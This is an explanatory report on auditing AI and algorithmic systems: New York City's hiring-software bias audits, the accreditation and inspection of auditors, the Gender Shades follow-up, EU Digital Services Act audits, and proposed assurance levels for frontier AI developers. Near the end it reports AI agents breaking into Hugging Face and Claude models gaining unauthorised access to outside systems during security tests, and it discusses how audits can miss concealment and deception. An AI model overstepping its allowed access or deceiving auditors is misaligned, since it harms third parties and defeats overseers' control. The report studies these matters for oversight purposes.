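Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Some carried out audits, while others prepared companies for them, advised on reducing bias, or certified that an audit had been done properly. They disagreed about whether one firm could do several of these jobs. Some thought an auditor could give advice and still be independent, and one said working closely with clients led to better data and so to a better audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they also gave advice.

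Some employers had another department of the same company do their audits, arguing that the department was independent. This seems to conflict with the city's rules, which bar anyone employed by the company that uses the tool from serving as the auditor.

Getting data was often the hardest part. The employer was legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often held the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two could prevent the auditor from seeing those records. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another said that some clients offered little data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem.

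The data that auditors did receive could be poor. The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some inferred them from names. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half of Americans are. An auditor pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily choose the rows that gave the best results, since the city gave almost no guidance on sampling.

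Interviewees who knew about the drafting said vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the law. Civil society groups had asked the city not to limit the law to software that "substantially" assists a decision, because employers could use that limit to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the limit, and the city kept it.

Several auditors still saw benefits, saying the law had led clients to document their systems and discuss the risks. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but improves the next ones. These are the views of people who sell audits and related services, and not every auditor with published work agreed to an interview. Their complaints about independence and data are perhaps more convincing because they reflect badly on their own industry.

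### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls did not reach the department.

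The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how the companies posted the results. Because all 32 companies had published audits, neither review shows how many other companies should have done so.

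The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to send complaints to the right staff, check that audits are renewed each year, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

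The city's legal powers are disputed. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or to demand documents, while Timko and Schmidt, whose company sells these audits, say proactive enforcement is allowed. The law lets the city go to court over a violation without first receiving a complaint, but it does not mention any power to inspect an employer's software. The department can therefore check published audits at any time, but may find it hard to test an employer's claim to be exempt.

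In January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for more investigations and higher fines. The promised interviews and demonstrations could help the city judge how much a company relies on its software. However, most would take place only after a complaint, and the city receives very few.

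## Training, accrediting and supervising auditors

New York City does not approve the people who audit hiring software, and one of the published audits relied on scores from a random number generator. Other industries have four main ways of preventing such poor work:

- Training teaches people how to audit.
- A technical standard describes how to do the work. For a bias audit, it might set the smallest acceptable number of applicants and say how to treat missing data.
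- Accreditation is a recognised body's statement that an auditor or audit firm is competent. The body can withdraw it.
- A licence is the state's permission to practise. Anyone who works without one breaks the law.

Raji and colleagues note that non-governmental bodies usually grant accreditation, while governments grant licences. The difference shrinks when a law requires auditors to be accredited, as the American rules on toy testing do.

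### Evidence on training and licensing

Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, according to a study cited by Raji and colleagues. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. AI auditors often have no common code, so they could easily disagree more than the food inspectors did.

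The earlier study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits also found that better-trained teams reported significantly more violations. This is weaker evidence than the trial, since companies may send their best teams to the worst factories. In financial auditing, teams with more experience and more knowledge of the client tend to do better audits.

The evidence on licensing is mixed. Three studies found that changing the licensing requirements for American accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality. Stricter requirements for dentists did not improve patients' average results. For teachers, one study linked stricter licensing to a wider spread of pupils' test scores, and another found no effect on scores. There is better evidence that licensing reduces the number of people who can do a job.

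These studies mostly compare stricter licences with looser ones, so they provide little evidence about a field like AI auditing, where anyone can claim to be an auditor and even a basic requirement might exclude the worst auditors.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to licensing, partly because they expect demand for AI audits to grow quickly and partly because government agencies lack the staff to do the inspections themselves. A regulator can still supervise accredited auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, may withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if the auditor refuses to show the agency its records or certifies a supplier that is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

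### Inspecting the auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects the firms that audit public companies. It must by law inspect a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors examine parts of selected audits to see whether the firm followed professional rules and standards. Public companies and securities brokers pay for the board through compulsory fees, and the SEC oversees it.

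Raji and colleagues cite two studies of the board's inspections. DeFond and Lennox found that inspections improved audit quality by prompting lower-quality auditors to leave the market. Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect did better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as the laws of their home countries.

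Inspections make it more likely that somebody will discover a lenient audit. In the earlier example of an auditor tempted to hide a serious fault, honesty paid only if the chance of discovery was above 12.5 per cent. Suppose hidden faults come to light only through inspections, and inspectors find half of the hidden faults in the audits they examine. They would have to examine more than a quarter of all audits, because:

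0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

Doubling the penalty to $4 million would halve the share of audits that they need to examine.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a similar body for AI. It would oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI. Its inspectors would examine a random sample of evaluations, plus those that had the most serious consequences or drew credible complaints. An IVO would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and it could not take new assignments after serious or repeated failures. The oversight body would not evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then have to judge its own work.

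Inspectors need rules to check auditors against, and AI auditing has few. Inspections could also make auditors harder to find. If inspections drove the worst tenth of accounting firms out of business, companies could hire one of the remaining firms, but AI has far fewer auditors to choose from.

### A small field with few shared methods

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Costanza-Chock and colleagues published the first comprehensive survey of AI auditing. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or closely related work, interviewed leading figures and received 152 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents came from the United States, Britain or the EU.

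Seven per cent of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Over three-quarters checked a system's accuracy or fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and four provided results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. Yet everyone named by several respondents as among the best in the field had published at least one audit.

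Respondents overwhelmingly wanted the law to require audits but were much less keen on accrediting auditors. The 75 respondents who ranked 13 possible regulatory measures put accreditation last. Almost two-thirds of all respondents had never audited an AI system, so auditors' reluctance to sit an exam cannot fully explain the low ranking.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on auditing AI systems made of several connected parts and found that more than half did not specify an auditor's role. In American aviation certification, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete a set course in quality management.

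Kalkar and colleagues report that qualified evaluators are few, and that many already work for frontier AI developers as staff or contractors. They cite research on the risk of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers know each other socially and hold similar views about which risks matter. Such evaluators could overlook the same problems as the developers even if the developers did not pay them. Training more computer scientists would only partly solve this, because an audit of classroom software also needs people who understand teaching, and an accessibility test needs people with disabilities.

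Skilled evaluators may still lack independence if someone else controls the computers, data, funding and model access they need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over this infrastructure from authority over an evaluation's design. It then examines the terms of access, whether the resources are good enough for the task, and whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's approval.

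In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running the models. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but that does not show they could have repeated the evaluation on their own.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The sample is small and comes from published documents, and the researchers count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource even though the funder may not renew it. Still, a government that wants more auditors should probably pay for computing power as well as courses. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only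 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power.

### A standing board for audit standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* argues that fixed standards for AI audits can do more harm than good. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and began to accept images and then create them, so a standard written for the original product would have missed much of what the later version could do. Outsiders also built AutoGPT, which used a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use the model's developer had not anticipated in its own tests.

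If a fixed standard sets a maximum level of bias and reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to stop just below the limit. Rival standards from different organisations also cause confusion, because nobody has the authority to decide which are obsolete.

The proposed board would keep revising the standards and advise auditors on new cases, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for accountants. Working groups would cover fields such as medicine. Companies, regulators, auditors and the public would take part. The board would also ask auditors to examine a company's safety culture, for example by surveying employees about risks and checking whether it has a clear procedure for stopping a model's training.

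Such a board would write standards but not punish auditors who ignored them, so AI would still need something like the PCAOB. Companies could also use their seats to weaken the standards. According to the paper, a board would not solve this problem, but open meetings would make it easier to see.

### Accrediting people and firms

Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI developers. Auditors would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify at higher levels and in specialisms. Kalkar and colleagues would limit an IVO's approval to particular kinds of work, so an expert in classroom software would not automatically be approved to assess a model's hacking capabilities. They say neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet, although ForHumanity already examines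 auditors for its own scheme.

The UK government also plans to build a profession gradually. In its 2025 roadmap, it promised to bring together professional and standards bodies to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills that people in AI assurance need, and guidance on the information they should receive from companies. Professional certification or registration could follow. This order is sensible because examiners need to know which skills to test, but a voluntary code will do little about auditors who don't sign it.

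The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the firms, rather than the individuals, that audit and certify AI management systems (the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI). Accreditation bodies can use the standard to check these certification firms.

Certification under the standard covers how a company manages AI, so a company with excellent procedures could still release a biased model. The standard includes rules on impartiality, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it regulates who controls the auditor. It does not apply their other two tests of independence, which concern shared technology and the reliability of the evidence.

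In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a single institution that would both accredit evaluators and fund their work. An evaluator that lost accreditation would also lose income, which would give the institution considerable power over evaluators.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Some evaluators have written rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the non-profit research group founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations.

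According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough computing power and time for a thorough assessment, and that they be free to decide its scope, its methods and how to present the results. They must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should ideally have access to its internals. People must not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

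The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, sets conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that frontier AI developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The letter also asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them disclose where they disagree.

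Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the Forum's 12 member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass the check while hoping to be hired by the company. AEF-1 also cannot prevent evaluators from softening their findings, which they may do so that the company invites them back.

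Bak-Coleman identifies gaps in the rules but does not show that any evaluation was dishonest. Some gaps would be easy to close, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers. A ban on recent employees would have a bigger downside, because it would exclude many of the few people who know how frontier models work.

### How strict should the rules be?

If standards are loose, auditors can reach different conclusions without breaking any rule, and companies can shop around for the most favourable one. Raji and colleagues cite a study of Belgian financial audits in which more detailed rules reduced errors and made auditors more independent. But they also cite accounting research suggesting that very detailed standards encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of developing their own judgement.

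*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* cites other studies in which general principles led to better audits than detailed rules, and suggests combining the two. In a bias audit, a rule could set the calculation and the minimum sample size, so that an auditor could not choose whichever method gave the most favorable result. A principle could require the auditor to report any serious problem, even if no rule mentioned it.

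Strict entry requirements could also keep out people who have found some of the worst failures. Journalists at ProPublica showed that software used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. A law that let only licensed auditors test AI systems could have prevented that work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that accreditation should not exclude journalists, independent researchers or community groups.

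Governments could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for mandatory audits and audits that involve confidential material. Anyone could still test a public product and publish the results, ideally with safe-harbour protection. A journalist who wanted to see a company's internal records would have to meet the same security requirements as an accounting firm.

Accreditation could also depend on what auditors can do rather than where they have worked. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, with some hidden among routine cases so that evaluators do not know when they are being tested. For example, an examiner could plant a known bias in hiring software and see which auditors find it. A small campaign group could pass a test that a large consultancy fails. However, examiners would need to keep inventing new faults, or auditors would learn to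 look only for the old ones.

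## Publishing findings and making companies act on them

Even an expert auditor achieves little if the company can bury the report. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's hiring software rejects suitable women twice as often as suitable men. The finding might then go through five steps:

1. The company reads a draft and points out factual errors. It might show, for example, that the auditor tested an old version.
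2. The auditor publishes the report without any trade secrets or personal data.
3. The company fixes the software by a set date, or explains why it will not.
4. An auditor tests the software again.
5. If the fault is still there, a regulator fines the company or orders it to stop using the software.

Raji and colleagues warn that letting a company review an audit report before publication can bias the report, since a company allowed to correct a date may also press for a milder conclusion. The auditor could instead leave the finding unchanged and print the company's objections next to it. Redaction carries a similar risk if the company decides what counts as secret, as AI laboratories have done in some reviews of their own safety work.

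### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Auditors can sometimes get a fault fixed just by publicizing it. For the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its version as Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same access as any customer.

Their main innovation was the test set, a collection of photographs of members of parliament. About 45 per cent were women and 46 per cent had darker skin. In other widely used collections, the share of people with darker skin was as low as 5.4 per cent, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose a program is wrong about 30 per cent of people with darker skin and never wrong about anyone else. Its overall error rate on such a collection would be:

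0.054 × 0.30 = 0.016, or 1.6 per cent

On the new test set it would be about 14 per cent.

In May 2017, all three products did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's was wrong about roughly 35 per cent of them. In December the researchers sent the companies the paper with the companies' names removed, and seven weeks later the New York Times published the results with the names included. Security researchers give companies similar notice. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and the other two companies did so after about 190 days.

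*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports an August 2018 repeat of the test, with Amazon and Kairos added. The table gives error rates in per cent. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
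|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

By 2018 the three named companies had lower error rates than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos, but this does not prove that being named made the difference. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also chose these two for specific reasons rather than at random. Amazon was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

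Two other facts suggest that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, by 18 to 30 percentage points. The second fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already too close to zero to fall much. The audit probably hastened the corrections at IBM and Microsoft, but nobody can say by how much. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to test every company first and then name some of them at random.

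The companies also fixed only what the audit had measured. It tested how well programs guessed a person's sex, but the police usually want to match two photographs of the same person. When NIST began to measure demographic differences in 2019, after Gender Shades, it tested 189 programs on matching. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. To improve its data, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to this use.

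### Facebook's job and housing advertisements

A company may also announce a correction that does not work. Raji and colleagues cite five investigations from 2019 to 2021 that found Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after promising to stop. An auditor who had finished after the first finding would have had only Facebook's word that it had stopped.

In one of the investigations, Ali and colleagues studied how Facebook's own software chose who saw an advertisement. Repeating a test of only the advertisers' options, as in the earlier housing example, would have missed discrimination caused by that software.

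A repeat audit needs to rerun the old test to check the repair and add at least one new test to check whether the fault now appears elsewhere. It should also use new data. Auditors may find it difficult to get access again. Civil rights groups and individual users had to obtain access through a legal settlement to study Facebook's advertising.

### What to publish, and when

Companies often keep bad results private when they can, as some employers apparently did with their audits under New York City's Local Law 144. Raji and colleagues propose a register of audit reports to prevent this while protecting trade secrets, an approach they call restricted transparency. Regulators could see more than the summaries, and shareholders might be able to inspect the full report in some circumstances.

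The US Food and Drug Administration does something like this for certain medical devices. It releases nothing about a device until it decides whether to approve it, then publishes a summary of the safety evidence and limited data from the company's file. Financial audits are more open. Anyone can search an official US database to find out who audited a listed company and which partner was in charge.

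A register would prevent selective publication only if auditors had to enter each audit when it began. If they entered only finished reports, a company could cancel an audit that was going badly and nobody else would know it had existed.

Another approach is to delay publication and use the threat of it to get faults fixed. According to Raji and colleagues, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does this for accounting firms. When government inspectors find defects at a firm, they keep them private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to act without the inspectors needing to fine it.

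The drawback is that the firm's clients and their investors may never learn about the defects. This would matter more for AI products that are already harming people. If software is unfairly rejecting them, tenants need to know now so that they can challenge the decisions. Twelve months is also a long time for a product that may change several times a year. A regulator could set a shorter deadline and reserve the grace period for faults that have not yet hurt anyone and security flaws that criminals could exploit. Somebody would still have to check the repair before the regulator agreed to keep the fault secret.

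Evidence from food hygiene suggests that publishing inspection results only sometimes improves behaviour. Raji and colleagues cite a study by Bavorova and colleagues, which found that food businesses in Berlin complied better with safety rules when the authorities had to publish inspection results. Other studies found similar schemes ineffective. One, by Ho, compared restaurant grades in ten places and found that inspectors gave inflated and inconsistent grades. Grading also took up time that inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards.

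The quality of the inspections may explain some of this difference, since a published grade is of little use to diners if another inspector would have given a different one. Publishing a bad audit result also puts less commercial pressure on an employer than a bad grade puts on a restaurant, because diners can eat elsewhere but job applicants cannot choose which software an employer uses. The audit result may be more useful to a regulator or an applicant's lawyer.

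Publication also lets others check the auditor. O'Rourke, who found the flaws in PricewaterhouseCoopers' inspections mentioned earlier, also found that confidentiality had kept researchers and campaigners from scrutinizing the firm's work.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act combines compulsory audits, publication and a duty to respond. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, about 45 million people, visit each month. The European Commission enforces these rules, which require each service to have an independent audit at least once a year. The official audit rules on EUR-Lex define the auditor as an organisation that the audited company has contracted, so the company chooses and pays its auditor.

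The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each of the company's legal duties, but may decline to give one without enough evidence. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. In the second year, for example, Google reported that its auditor had found five of its services compliant with 331 of 352 duties, or 94 per cent, but none of the five received a positive overall opinion.

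A company that receives anything less than a positive report has one month to adopt a formal response. The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the company to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, and to set out any alternative measures. According to EU Reporter, the audit report goes to the Commission and a national authority, and the company must publish it within three months of completing the response. The company may redact sensitive information before publication.

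KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge it. On this duty, 43 per cent of the audit reports gave a negative opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive report. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025.

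The fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 per cent may reflect real improvement, but it could also reflect auditors declining to judge more duties, because the percentages exclude duties on which they gave no opinion. If an auditor rates eight duties positive and two negative, 20 per cent are negative. If the auditor instead gives no opinion on those two, the figure is zero. KPMG also audits some of these platforms itself, and four of the services were new in 2025.

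### Opinions that auditors withheld

Auditors withheld many opinions where the Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook in the first round, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows this, and points out that an outside check would be most useful for these duties. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence available and say that the Commission might know more.

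Holznagel also found that EY mostly copied the wording of the law as its audit criteria and used Facebook's own definitions for the vague terms. The two companies had agreed in their contract that EY would not interpret the law. Facebook defined handling certain complaints "without undue delay" as doing so within 72 hours, so EY could check whether Facebook met its own deadline but not whether the deadline was short enough. The reports at least make such definitions public, so outsiders can now dispute them.

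The auditors were similarly cautious about algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithmic systems. Yet the Act requires platforms to assess the risks from recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees. EY compared YouTube's code and documents with its public description of the system's main parameters, but apparently did not assess the risks itself.

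X, formerly Twitter, had a stricter auditor in the first round. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on its handling of risks to society, even though the Commission was investigating the same matter. For example, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the law was unclear and the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation.

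Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for doing so, and some audit laws require such changes. X followed the formal procedure by explaining its refusal, but the next auditor did not say whether the faults remained. A rule could require a new auditor to follow up every unresolved finding of the previous one. This rule would work better if the company could not choose the new auditor.

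*Addressing the regulatory gap* relays the concern that platforms could use their market power to capture their auditors. To address this, it proposes giving campaign groups and journalists access to platform data, as the Act already does for academic researchers. Campaign groups and journalists could then test a company's claims without depending on it for business.

Many reports from the third round came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compared their child protection with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Auditors can use such guidelines instead of the company's own definitions. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its users, arguing that doing so would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument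 and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

### From a negative opinion to a fine

Pornhub could refuse twice because an auditor has no power to punish. Only the Commission can fine these platforms under the Act's special rules, and it has to reach its own legal findings first. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by January 2026. Two of those investigations had ended with binding promises from the company and one with a fine.

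The Commission imposed that fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. Albert notes that the investigation had been open since 2023 and that X's handling of wider risks, which FTI had strongly criticised, was still under investigation. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

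It is unclear whether the audits contributed to either fine. The Commission could make the audits more effective by setting a deadline for companies to address each negative opinion and opening an investigation if the next auditor finds the same fault. Insurers and courts could also act on published findings, as Falco and colleagues hoped, but they have little to use when an auditor withholds an opinion.

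The system will soon cover a leading AI product. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and it must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI estimated ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. If ChatGPT's auditor also declines to give any assurance on algorithms, the audit will cover little of the chatbot.

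### Favourable audits as publicity

Companies are usually happy to publish good results, and a narrow result can make a product look better than it is. Clearview AI, for example, used a method from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to claim that its face recognition software was "100% accurate", while it was facing legal action in California, Illinois and the EU over its photographs. Raji and colleagues use the claim to illustrate how companies can use an audit as cover for deeper failures.

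Mentioning the ACLU also gave the claim some of the credibility of a well-known civil rights group. But anyone can use a published method, and doing so does not mean its inventor checked or approved the result.

A perfect score also depends on the number of tests. If a program makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about:

3 ÷ n

If a program makes no mistakes in 300 tests, its true error rate could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, it could make 10,000 mistakes if the police ran a million searches.

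Companies can also improve a score by leaving out the difficult cases. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. The follow-up audit found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, while the auditors counted every answer. IBM's figure might be fair for a customer who discards answers below that threshold, but it would mislead anyone else.

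An auditor can make this kind of publicity harder by agreeing with the company on the wording of any public claim before the work begins. The contract could require the company to state the version, the question and the number of tests whenever it mentions the result, and could allow the auditor to correct misleading advertisements in public. Clearview had no such contract with the ACLU, so such a case would need a regulator with powers over false advertising, or a register showing customers that no outside audit had taken place.

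## Audits of frontier AI companies in practice

A company that advertises one narrow result may know what it is leaving out, but an auditor can mislead people by accident. Brundage and colleagues warn about abstraction errors, such as when an auditor examines one AI model carefully and leaves the impression that the whole company is safe.

### How an audit of one model can mislead

An auditor who examines only a company's best-known model may miss a riskier one. Developers also have unfinished models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model, "Model 2", was available only inside the company. It is covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and was slightly more capable overall than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models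 reveals a deeper problem* that 95 per cent of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were running on an unreleased model, which an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed.

The auditor has to know that such a model exists before examining it. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking how the company uses its computing hardware. Suppose its chips can provide 100 million hours of computing a year, and the projects that the auditor knows about account for 80 million. The auditor can ask how the company used the other 20 million. The company may keep poor records, or it may have trained a model that it did not mention. This accounting is technically difficult, so in a short audit the auditor will probably have to take the company's word.

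An audit can also become misleading when the company changes the system around a model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 98 per cent of those answers. Two dangerous requests in every thousand then succeed. If the company loosens the filter after customer complaints, so that it blocks only 90 per cent, ten in every thousand succeed. That is five times as many, even though the model is the one the auditor tested. Giving the model a new tool, or sending some requests to a different model, can also change the risk.

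Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of an unnoticed misconfiguration it was connected to the real internet. An auditor who read only the test plan would have thought the models were cut off from the internet.

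### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, favourable or not. For example, an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
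| Access | API access to several versions of a model; a few internal documents; some interviews | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and sample logs; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Full access for several audit teams; tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
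| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
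| Readiness, as predicted in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than deception. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company says. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they were given is the one customers use, but they still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception, and its auditors cannot be paid by the company. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

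They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These might be companies that, in the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. If the estimates are roughly right, even audits at the highest levels would cost less than the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which costs $13 million. But computing could make audits much more expensive. In their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the outside researchers used about $400,000 of computing on OpenAI's models. That amount, which excludes salaries, is as much as some entire AAL-1 audits were expected to cost.

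### The predictions and what happened in 2026

Brundage and colleagues believed that AAL-1 audits had already taken place, which made their prediction for that level the easiest. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first. Three of the paper's authors worked at METR and so were classifying their own organisation's work, but the classification seems fair. Anthropic had given METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. The review concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 rather than the company as a whole.

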